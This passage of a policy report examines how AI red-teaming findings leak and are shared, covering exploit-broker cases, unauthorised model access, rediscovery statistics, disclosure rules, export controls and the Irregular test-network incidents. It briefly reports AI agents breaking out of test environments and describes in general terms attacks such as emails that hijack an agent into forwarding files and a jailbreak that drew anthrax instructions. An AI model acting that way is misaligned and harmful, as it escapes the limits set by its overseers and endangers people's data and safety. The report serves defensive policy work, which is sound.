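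MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that the US Treasury found that Operation Zero, the broker that bought the tools, had sold them to at least one unauthorised user. Williams also discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. The official loss figure of $35 million is less certain. Zero Day could not establish its source, although Williams had given the FBI a similar estimate for at least two of the tools.

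The iPhone kit may be another Trenchant product that leaked. During 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw it used first by a surveillance company's customer, then by suspected Russian spies and finally by criminals operating from China. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reports in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* that two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed at least part of it. It is not established that Williams sold the kit, and Google could not tell how it had changed hands.

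For firms that test AI, the most useful lesson is that the person in charge may be the source of a leak. An air gap keeps strangers out, but Williams was entitled to use the network. A testing firm's senior people may have the widest access to its attack methods and also investigate when something goes missing, so a government client would be wise to require that someone outside the firm investigate any suspected leak. The case is a weaker guide to motive. The Russian broker promised Williams $2 million, in line with a bounty it had publicly advertised, but it is less clear that anyone would pay so much for a jailbreak that a developer might soon block.

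### Leaks from AI testing

At least one documented leak involved a contractor who evaluated AI models, though it exposed access to a model rather than an attack technique. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies because it was so good at finding security flaws.

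One member of the group that accessed Anthropic's Mythos model without authorization worked for an Anthropic contractor. This person had permission to use Anthropic's models and software for evaluation work, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The group then guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. They had learned the format from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company that also sold red-teaming to Reflection.

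Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyber attacks but still had access to it. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. Neither account mentions stolen jailbreaks or attack tools.

A leak of attack techniques would be hard to recognise. Trenchant could confirm its loss because a broker was selling a component of the firm's software, but a developer that finds a familiar jailbreak in its logs can't easily tell whether the user stole it, read about it or invented it. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that such leaks are rare.

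### How likely is a leak?

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought the Mythos leak was "bound to happen". Anthropic had given access to only 40 companies, but he thought thousands of people in them probably had it.

Smaller groups are risky too. Suppose 40 people can reach a collection of attack methods, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, deliberately or by accident. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

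1 − (1 − 0.005)^40 ≈ 0.18

or about 18 per cent. Over five years it rises to 63 per cent. With 1,000 people instead of 40, a leak within one year is almost certain.

The 0.5 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the true rate for AI testers, so the calculation is more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating the risk. Cutting the group to ten people lowers the yearly chance of a leak to about 5 per cent. If the group stays at 40 but the developer fixes the weakness within a month, the chance of a leak before the fix is under 2 per cent. Where a fix exists, making it quickly therefore reduces the risk more than restricting access does. Both figures leave out break-ins to the server where everyone's files are stored, a risk that hardly depends on how many people have access.

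### Would attackers find the weakness anyway?

Finding an attack usually takes much more skill and time than using one, which is the basic argument for restricting access to what testers discover. UK AISI's red team took about six hours to find a ChatGPT jailbreak, but anyone who obtained it could use it without the team's skill or those hours of work. Restricting access also gives the developer time to respond.

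In Gray Swan's hijacking contest, attacks that succeeded against the better-defended models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, according to CAISI, while attacks on the weaker models transferred less well to the better-defended ones. Firms that test the most secure models will therefore tend to hold the methods that would do the most damage elsewhere. Even if the developer of a tested model fixes it, other developers' models may remain open to the same attack.

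The usual argument against secrecy is that attackers will rediscover the weakness, so withholding it mainly keeps defenders ignorant. Governments have argued about this for years over ordinary software. US agencies that find a flaw have to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying, and the decision depends partly on how likely somebody else is to find it. Two research teams published estimates of that likelihood in 2017.

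RAND studied a private group's collection of zero-day exploits. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the chance that an outsider would independently discover a given flaw was 5.7 per cent within a year and under 1 per cent within 90 days. The average exploit had a life expectancy of 6.9 years, although 40 per cent of the flaws became public during the period the data covered.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rediscovery rates in a study of more than 2,600 flaws in widely used software. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties had reported the same flaw. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system. A first version of the paper had put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent, as The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder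 to keep secret than first thought*. The researchers then removed many of the duplicate reports for Chrome after finding that they came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice.

The two teams measured different things. RAND studied flaws that a skilled group had chosen for attacks and kept secret, whereas Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported for repair, some of which were probably easier to find. RAND's 5.7 per cent is a yearly rate, but the 12.7 per cent is a share of all the flaws in records covering several years. Herr and Ablon (2017) presented the two studies together in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* and warned that the choice of time interval can change the result considerably.

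Both rates may also be too low. RAND compared a private collection with public records, so it could not count flaws that another group had also found and kept secret. Lillian Ablon, who co-wrote the study, acknowledged in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that comparing several private collections would have been better, and that the results apply only to similar data. In Herr and colleagues' data for Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure, possibly because people stop reporting a flaw once the maker has fixed it, which would hide some later rediscoveries.

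### AI has changed the rate for software

AI tools have probably made these estimates obsolete even for ordinary software. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system, complained that people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that, according to Linux's new documentation, several researchers often find such a flaw on the same day. Torvalds concluded that flaws found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. He wanted people to stop sending them to a private list, where they couldn't see what others had already submitted.

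*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models below the frontier could find real software flaws that other AI systems had already discovered. They could find most of the flaws across multiple runs, but not in any single run. Scanning the same code repeatedly was the most consistent way to find more, and using several models helped further because they missed different flaws.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) set a harder task, using six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight model Kimi K2 found none. In both experiments the models were told which files to examine, so a real attacker using the same models would have had to search more. Whether a flaw is rediscovered appears to depend on how many people are looking and how much computation they can use. Some of the Mythos flaws might have stayed secret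 for longer than a flaw that a single scan can find with little computation.

Easier discovery of vulnerabilities has helped software companies as well as attackers. *SoK* (2026) found public records consistent with the idea that people without a track record can now discover vulnerabilities. But software companies' own disclosures, which used to grow more slowly than those of outside researchers and bounty programmes, have recently grown faster. This reversal suggests that the owners of the code have gained most so far.

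### Rediscovery in AI models

There is no comparable rediscovery rate for weaknesses in AI models, and the software figures are a poor substitute. Two people have found the same software flaw if they have found the same mistake in the code, but it is less clear when two jailbreaks are the same. They may use the same trick in different words, or look similar but work for different reasons. The rediscovery rate will therefore be high or low depending on how broadly the researcher defines a match.

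An attacker can use any jailbreak that gets the forbidden answer, not just the one the testers found. UK AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, so a capable attacker who keeps trying will probably find a jailbreak too. Keeping a particular jailbreak secret is therefore of limited value against experts, though it may still stop people who could copy an attack but not invent one.

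Some AI attack methods seem hard to rediscover. In the hijacking contest, four families of attack each came from a single participant. The contest lasted only three weeks, and participants may have stopped looking once they had something that worked. Still, this result is the best available evidence that an unusual method might stay secret for a while.

Software studies also assume that a weakness ends when the maker fixes it and users install the update. Many weaknesses in AI models have no such fix. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running the same version indefinitely, and an attack technique that works on it will keep working.

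The leak calculation shows why all this matters. Let L be the yearly chance that the testers leak a method and r the chance that an attacker finds it independently. If the two are independent, the chance that attackers have the method by the end of the year is

1 − (1 − L)(1 − r)

Perfect secrecy would reduce the attackers' chance to r, a drop of L(1 − r). If L is 18 per cent, as in the group of 40, and r is 5.7 per cent, as in RAND's study, their chance falls from about 23 per cent to 5.7 per cent. If r is instead 90 per cent, it falls only from about 92 to 90 per cent. Strict rules make sense in the first case, but in the second they would be nearly as burdensome and bring almost no benefit.

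A sensible policy would restrict some outputs of a test more than others. Common jailbreaks need little protection. An automated tool that defeats the best-protected models needs much stricter controls, as does access to a model without its safeguards, because an outsider can't easily reproduce either.

### Limiting access and choosing what to publish

The simplest way to limit the spread is need-to-know access, where people see only what their own work requires. An engineer repairing an email agent needs the attack that broke it, but not the program that found the attack or the results from other developers' models. The drawback is that fewer people can notice a connection between two findings, and a minor flaw often becomes serious because of such a connection.

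Secure storage should account for how Williams stole the code. A disconnected network gives little protection if staff can plug in a portable drive, so a firm also has to control copying and have someone other than its managers review the copying records. It needs to clean transcripts before circulating them, because they may contain real passwords that an agent collected. When a contract ends, the firm should delete whatever it has no agreed reason to keep.

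Deciding what to publish is harder because publication has benefits. Companies that use AI agents need to know how attackers hijack them, and outside researchers can't check a government's claims about a test without some detail. UK AISI publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot that gave the anthrax instructions, so readers learned that such a failure was possible but not which product to try.

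Partial publication of this sort works best when the missing part is hard to reconstruct. A report can give the success rate, the general type of attack and the defences that helped, while leaving out the exact wording and the code. But even a small hint can save an attacker a lot of searching. The models in *HoF-Bench* were told where to look, and they eventually found most of the flaws. Naming the component that failed may therefore reveal more than the author intends.

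Delaying publication of an attack technique is useful only if someone uses the time to defend against it. The maker of flawed software can write a patch. For a weakness that nobody can fully repair, the developer can add monitoring or another filter, and the testers should publish when those are ready, because waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing.

### Export controls

Governments can also restrict the sale of attack tools abroad. The main international agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states, including Russia, coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civil and military uses. It is not legally binding, so each member applies the shared list of controlled items through national law.

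In 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", largely out of concern that companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The term roughly means software specially designed to avoid a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections. It must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal operation so that it carries out instructions from outside. The controls cover the systems and programs used to create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

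When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2015 to apply these controls, security companies objected that they might need a licence to send a testing tool to a colleague abroad, or even to report a flaw to a foreign software maker. The department did not adopt that version. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to incidents.

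The US rule that took effect in March 2022 also has a broad exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send the controlled items to most countries for security work without a licence. It excludes most sales to the governments of certain countries, including China and Russia, and some sales to private customers there. It also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that somebody will use the item on a system without the owner's permission.

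On a plain reading, these controls cover few attacks on AI models. A jailbreak is ordinary text, which is hard to describe as specially designed software. An email that hijacks an agent comes closer to that description, because it can defeat a protection and extract data. But the agent's program still runs as written, and only the model's response changes. A tool like Shade, which generates such messages automatically, would probably fall outside the controls for the same reason.

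Tests of a model's hacking ability are more likely than other tests to fall under export controls. A program that lets a model write exploits and launch them against a network could well count as software for creating or delivering intrusion software. A detailed solution to a cyber range might include controlled technology. A firm that builds either for a foreign government should get legal advice before sending it, even if an exception turns out to apply.

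US export controls also have a large gap, because they generally don't apply to information that is freely available to the public. A firm may need a licence to send a technique privately to one foreign customer, but not to publish it where anyone, including attackers, can read it. The exemption is worth having because it protects open research, but it means that testers can't rely on export controls to decide what they should publish.

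Prosecutors charged Williams with stealing trade secrets and did not need export law to convict him. The Treasury also imposed sanctions on his buyer. Trade-secret law could protect a private collection of jailbreaks too, if it is valuable because it is secret and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. But that law protects the owner's property, so it would not stop a firm from selling its own methods to a reckless customer.

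For legitimate testers, the main burden of the present rules is probably working out whether they apply. A new AI security firm with 20 staff may not have the export lawyers that a large defence contractor has. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export even inside the United States, and AI security teams often include several nationalities. Extending the controls to jailbreaks would make this much worse, since a British tester might then have to check the law before telling an American developer which sentence had jailbroken its model.

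## Who is told what: rules for sharing test findings

Export controls cover few test findings, so other rules mostly determine who hears about a weakness. These include the testing firm's contract, the security profession's customs on disclosure, colour-coded labels, a US law that protects companies when they share information, and official secrecy. Different bodies set these rules, the penalties for breaking them range from nothing to prison, and a firm may have to follow several that conflict.

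### The contract

The firm and its customer agree on a confidentiality clause before testing starts. The clause typically bars the firm from sharing what it learns about the customer's systems, except with people named in the contract or when a law or court requires disclosure. A firm that breaks the clause risks a claim for damages, a court order to stop disclosing the information, and the loss of the customer.

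The customer largely decides who hears about a finding, although a government's agreement with the developer may restrict what the government can share.

Confidentiality terms cause trouble when a weakness affects more than one product. A firm that works for four developers may learn from one of them about an attack that endangers customers of the other three, but its contract may forbid it from warning those developers. The firm can ask for permission, but a developer has little commercial reason to help its competitors and may fear that a leak will name it.

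### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a weakness first tells whoever can fix it, and tells others only after it is fixed or an agreed time has passed. Researchers and software makers developed this custom themselves, and in most cases no law requires it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such reports since the 1980s, normally sets a deadline of 45 days, and Google's Project Zero sets one of 90. The deadline gives the finder some leverage, since a company that ignores the report knows that publication is coming.

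A person who breaks an embargo, the period in which everyone who knows about a flaw agrees to keep quiet, loses trust and may be left out of the next one. There is no fine unless a contract also forbids early publication. The breach can harm other people far more than the person who committed it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two embargoes that failed in one week of October. Details of a flaw called php2shell appeared on a public forum a day early, and somebody sent a batch of Linux flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private one. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, complained mainly about the aftermath of the php2shell leak. Security firms and researchers raced to reproduce the flaw, one researcher published a reconstruction before a patch existed, and attackers were trying to exploit it before most administrators knew they had a problem. According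 to Hackaday, an attacker with AI tools may need only hours to turn published details into a working attack.

Embargoes are harder to manage when many companies share a flaw, because telling only a few is unfair to the rest and a large group is likely to leak. In 2014 a few companies got early notice of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, and then advertised that they were already safe while the makers of Linux systems were still unprepared. The embargo on the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre included more companies and lasted nearly six months, but it collapsed six days early.

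The customary 90-day deadline suits AI agents less well than ordinary software, because the developer may have no repair to release by then. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that "there's no patch to issue" when a model uses access it should not have had. He added that such failures may not recur in the same form, so defenders have no signature to look for.

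### Traffic Light Protocol labels

While an embargo lasts, people need a quick way to show how far a document may travel. Most use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains. The sender chooses one of these labels:

- RED, for named recipients only;
- AMBER, for the recipient's organisation and those of its clients who need to know, or AMBER+STRICT for the organisation alone;
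- GREEN, for a trusted community;
- CLEAR, for anyone.

The labels have "no legal teeth whatsoever," in Hackaday's words, and work only because everyone agrees to respect them. Anyone who ignores a label may receive fewer reports in future. But a contract can give the labels legal force by requiring the firm to obey them, and adding this requirement takes almost no effort.

Testing firms should be careful with plain AMBER, which lets a recipient share information with clients who need to know. A testing firm's clients may include the sender's competitors, so a rival could read a developer's AMBER report without anyone breaking the rules. AMBER+STRICT avoids this. AI tools create a similar problem, because an engineer who pastes a restricted report into a commercial chatbot has passed it to another company, possibly the competitor the sender wanted to keep it from.

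### The 2015 Act

Companies may keep quiet about a weakness because they fear being sued for sharing it. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 Act") to reduce that fear. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the federal government. Companies that do so get protection from liability for the sharing, an antitrust exemption, confidentiality, and some protection from regulators, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. A company that does not meet the 2015 Act's conditions may lose these protections, but the Act imposes no fine.

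The antitrust exemption could be valuable to AI developers, since competitors who exchange technical information in private otherwise need legal advice. But the Act protects only some test findings, because its definitions concern threats to computer systems and the information on them. These definitions readily cover an email that hijacks an agent and steals files, but they are hard to apply to a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, since no computer system is harmed. Lawyers could argue that the jailbreak defeats a security control, but a firm might not want to be the first to try that argument in court.

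The Act also leaves private contracts in force. A testing firm that has promised a developer to keep a finding secret cannot use the Act as a defence for breaking that promise. Confidentiality agreements usually make an exception for disclosures that the law requires, but it would not apply here because sharing under the Act is voluntary. The firm therefore needs permission in its contract to share such a finding.

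The Act may expire soon. It lapsed briefly during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress then extended it to 30 September, and later to 11 December 2026. As of 23 November, Congress had not renewed it beyond that date, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

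Most of the people involved want a longer renewal. The House passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, and 35 business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate has not begun debating its own version because a vote to start failed 50 to 46 in July for unrelated reasons. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long renewal include a free-speech provision, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports.

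If the Act lapses again, material that companies have already shared will stay protected, but anything they share afterward will not be. Test contracts like DSIT's often ran for six months, much longer than the Act has left, so a firm that signs one now would be unwise to rely on the Act for permission to warn anybody.

### Classification

Classification has the heaviest penalties of all these rules, and only governments can impose it. In the United States, authorized officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may then see it. Someone who reveals it may go to prison, and a firm that handles it carelessly may lose its clearance and the work that depends on it.

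Officials may classify a jailbreak that a firm finds while working for the government, even on the day they receive the report, whereas a firm cannot classify one it finds while working for a developer. Classification can keep the finding from the engineers who could defend the model against it, because they often have no clearance. Officials usually deal with this by writing an unclassified version, which might include the attack itself but omit how a hostile state had been using it.

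In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an "AI threat fusion center" where government and industry would examine AI threats together, citing classification barriers between agencies and companies among other problems. These barriers will probably cause more difficulty, since CAISI's agreements with developers already allow testing in classified settings.

Governments can also keep material private without classifying it. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework under which the government may review frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration did not publish the framework. So outsiders cannot check what the developers have agreed to hand over, or whether it includes a testing firm's report.

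### The CISA playbook

In January 2025 CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a voluntary guide for companies that build, supply or use AI systems and want to share security information. The agency wrote it through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with private companies and other governments.

CISA encourages companies to report suspicious activity and new attack methods without waiting for an incident. For an actual incident or vulnerability, companies can use the playbook's checklist to describe what happened, how they found out, which models and other components are affected, how serious the effects may be, any technical traces of the attacker, and what they have done in response. They can also put a TLP label on the report. CISA refers companies to the 2015 Act for legal protection.

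CISA's staff then check the report and compare it with what they already know. They may warn other organisations that the weakness could affect, work with the developer on disclosure, tell partners how to detect the attack, or publish an advisory. The sender's TLP label limits how widely they can share the details. CISA does not promise to do any of this, and the playbook gives it no power to make a developer fix anything.

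CISA developed the playbook with the help of two exercises in 2024, which involved about 150 people from federal agencies, companies and foreign governments. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia in June. Participants discussed how AI incidents differ from ordinary ones, and CISA used the results to start the playbook. Scale AI hosted the second in San Francisco in September. Participants worked through an imaginary incident in a financial company's AI system, and their comments went into the draft.

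Rehearsing a draft with its future users is a good way to find out which questions they cannot answer, but both exercises took place well before AI agents broke into real companies during tests. The checklist suits a company that has suffered an attack better than a testing firm with a new attack method. The testing firm has no intruder to describe and perhaps no victims. Its most useful facts are how many attempts it made, how many worked, and whether other models are likely to have the same weakness. A firm could add these facts to a vulnerability report, and CISA would do well to ask for them in the next edition.

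### Where a report would go now

Since the playbook appeared, the US government has created new channels without making clear how they fit together. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre. Banks, hospitals and other industries have had such centres for years, where competitors share warnings about attacks. The AI centre does not appear to have opened by November 2026.

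The nearest working substitute is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026 under an executive order. AI developers and providers of essential services are to use it to share software flaws that advanced AI systems discover and to avoid duplicating one another's work, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration did not specify at the launch which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Mondaq names the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as its managers. Gold Eagle distributes its findings through VINCE, the Carnegie Mellon platform that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure.

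Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in software, not weaknesses in AI models, though the two overlap a little. In CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, the conventional software flaws would have suited a system like Gold Eagle, but the hijacking method would have had no obvious place in it.

A careful report could also be overlooked among so many. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, the platform is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort them. The official, Jay Gazlay, said that most vulnerabilities can safely go unrepaired and that he needs to see proof before he tells anyone to act, so a firm that wants attention should include a demonstration. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* considered the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown, but thought it could help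 organisations decide what to fix first.

Gold Eagle, the government's newest channel, also depends on the 2015 Act, which the government has let lapse twice. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration itself regarded the programme as "fundamentally at risk" if the Act expired (Federal News Network).

CISA's position has weakened. In October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. CISA normally does much of that work but had no announced role in the task force (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). The agency was still missing a month later, and experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it (Geller,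 *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to Reuters (cited in EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). CISA had written a playbook on much the same subject less than two years earlier.

CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, and in spring 2026 the administration proposed cutting the agency's programmes by $700 million, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). CISA still handles disclosure through VINCE and helped write the federal guidance of October 2026 on containing agents. A testing firm can therefore still report a software flaw to CISA, but it has less reason than in early 2025 to expect a quick answer. It also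 may not know which office is in charge when the weakness is in a model.

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations around the chipmaker Nvidia, published plans for an industry channel called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence, tell affected organisations promptly, and analyse the causes without assigning blame. No single vendor would control the findings. Krell expects near misses to be the most useful part, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news (Infosecurity Magazine). SAFE is still a draft open for comment, and nobody has shown that competitors will use it to report their embarrassing failures.

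### What developers have promised to share

The largest developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an information-sharing agreement as members of the Frontier Model Forum. It covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its implementation and use unclear. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors," but it is hard to decide who the right actors are when one of them is a competitor.

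Developers have also made promises to government. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored how well the companies had kept their word. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, four of them on information sharing:

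- whether the company shares information with other companies;
- whether it shares information with government;
- whether it has a forum or other mechanism for sharing;
- whether that forum or mechanism shares information on risks.

A company got a point for an indicator only if its own public documents showed that it did what the indicator described. The average score across the 30 indicators was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Part of their advantage may come from the choice of indicators, since two of the four on information sharing give a company credit for having such a forum.

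This method works better for a promise such as running a bounty programme, which a company has to advertise, than for information sharing, much of which is confidential. A developer that privately warned the government about every dangerous finding but never mentioned it in public would get no point, the same as a developer that told the government nothing. The companies had not promised to publish evidence of their sharing, and Wang and colleagues accept that some may not be free to reveal what they have told governments. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, so the scores are best read as a measure of what companies had documented by then, and they can't show how those companies behaved in the incidents of 2026.

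Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done to meet a commitment, for example six months after making it. If the commitment is to share information, a developer could publish the number of warnings it sent to governments and to competitors without revealing their contents. That would at least distinguish companies that share privately from those that don't share.

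### One weakness, several developers

To see how these rules would combine, suppose the US government hires a firm to attack one developer's email agent. The firm finds a way to hijack the agent and make it forward files to a stranger. The method does not rely on anything specific to this agent, so it probably works on three rivals' agents too. The finding is unclassified, and the contract lets the government decide who hears about it.

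The firm cannot try the attack on the rivals' products, because its authorisation covers only the agent it was hired to attack. The government's testers may be able to, if their agreements with those developers allow it. Otherwise they have to give the rivals enough information to run the test themselves. The table shows one reasonable plan. Its times are only examples, since no rule sets them.

| Recipient | What it would receive | When |
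|---|---|---|
| The hiring government | The full report, with the attack, the transcripts and the number of attempts (RED) | The day the firm confirms the finding |
| The developer of the tested agent | The same, and a contact at the firm who can answer questions (RED) | The same day or the next |
| Rival developers | The method and a few working examples, without the first developer's name or transcripts (AMBER+STRICT) | Within a week |
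| Allied governments | A summary, and the method itself if they have testers who can use it (AMBER+STRICT) | At the same time as the rivals |
| The public | The type of attack, how often it worked and which defences help, without the exact wording (CLEAR) | When defences are in place, or after 90 days |

The most debatable choice is how soon to tell rival developers, because telling them increases the number of people who could leak the attack. Suppose, as in the earlier leak calculation, that each person who knows the attack has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of leaking it. The chance of a leak within 90 days is about 2 per cent if 20 people know, and about 12 per cent if 100 people at five organisations know. But if all the developers can deploy a defence within 30 days, the chance of a leak before then is only about 4 per cent, even with 100 people. Not telling the rivals makes a leak less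 likely, but leaves their customers exposed to anyone who finds the same attack independently. Since the first developer's public announcement could also alert attackers, telling the rivals beforehand seems clearly right.

Intelligence agencies commonly follow a rule that a country receiving another's information may not pass it on without that country's consent. If the British government received the method from the US government on those terms, it could not warn a British company running a vulnerable agent until the US government agreed. When the hiring government sends the summary to its allies, it should choose a label that lets them warn their own companies.

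If the case were different, some parties might learn of the finding late or not at all. If the government classified the finding, the rivals would have to wait for an unclassified version. If the first developer had paid for the test, it could fix its own agent without telling anyone else in the table. A contract can prevent this with a clause that lets the firm warn other developers about a shared weakness after, say, 14 days, without naming the customer. Developers might accept such a clause more readily if they all signed the same one, because each would then benefit from the others' tests.

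### How the news of the Irregular incidents came out

In 2026, a fault in Irregular's tests, an open internet connection, affected four developers, and information about it moved much less smoothly. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the problem and notified Irregular, and that Meta learned about its own case from Irregular. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular told the relevant developers in late July.

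Each developer then made its own announcement. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. OpenAI followed on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*. Meta confirmed its case within days. Google said nothing publicly until September, when it confirmed its own case after press inquiries. This was seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement and about four months after Google's incidents in May.

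On 7 August, after three developers' cases had become public, a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected. Its spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details" (Martin 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The spokesperson also said that there were "no current open issues," but would not explain whether that referred to faulty settings or undisclosed incidents. If Google was among the developers Irregular told in late July, as the firm's later statement implies, Irregular already knew the answer to the reporter's question. The firm's postmortem also omitted the total number of incidents, and security experts criticised it as incomplete, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

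The best available explanation for the caution is legal. Irregular held logs and transcripts of the models' reasoning, and nobody had settled whether it could lawfully share them with the developers. *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם*, a Hebrew article in Globes, reports that lawyers for all the parties had to work on the question. Meanwhile, each developer investigated its own part, and for some days nobody knew whether there had been serious damage. Irregular has only about 50 employees, and its customers include some of the richest companies in the world, so it was poorly placed to announce their incidents for them.

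This is a good reason for taking a few days to establish the facts and for not naming customers, but not for refusing to say how many were affected. The number alone would have revealed no transcripts and identified nobody. Nor did the usual argument for an embargo apply, that secrecy protects users until a fault is repaired, because Irregular's chief executive says the firm repaired this one on the day it learned of it.

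The silence also made the cases look for weeks like separate breakouts by different companies' models, when they were "substantially one problem at one supplier," as Constantin put it. Officials who believed the breakouts were separate might reasonably have worried most about the models. Had they known about the shared fault, they would also have wanted to check who else used the same supplier. The British government had a direct interest in such a check because it had bought tests from Irregular under the company's old name. It is not publicly known when any government learned that the incidents were connected.

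All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers exploitable flaws that could compromise AI safety or security. A misconfigured test network arguably counts as such a flaw. The developers have not said that they used the agreement to share findings in July, and their separate announcements give no sign that they did.

The parties could have avoided much of the legal delay by agreeing how to handle transcripts before the tests began. A transcript may contain the reasoning of a developer's unreleased model, the firm's private test material and a victim's passwords, so all three parties have grounds to object to its release. They are less likely to object to a short incident record that lists the times, the outside addresses the agent contacted, what it did there and which credentials it obtained. A contract could require the firm to send this record to the developer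 and the victim within a day or two, and to tell its other customers about the fault at the same time, without waiting for a decision on the full transcript. A government that buys tests could insist on being among the customers notified.

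## Vetting, independence and liability of testing firms

Before a government negotiates terms like these, it has to choose a firm it can trust to attack an AI system. Several governments have tried to make that choice easier for ordinary penetration testing through approval schemes, licences and special rules for banks. Irregular's 2026 tests, which ran with an open internet connection although the models were told there was none, are a good case for judging whether those arrangements would help with AI.

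### Schemes for ordinary penetration testers

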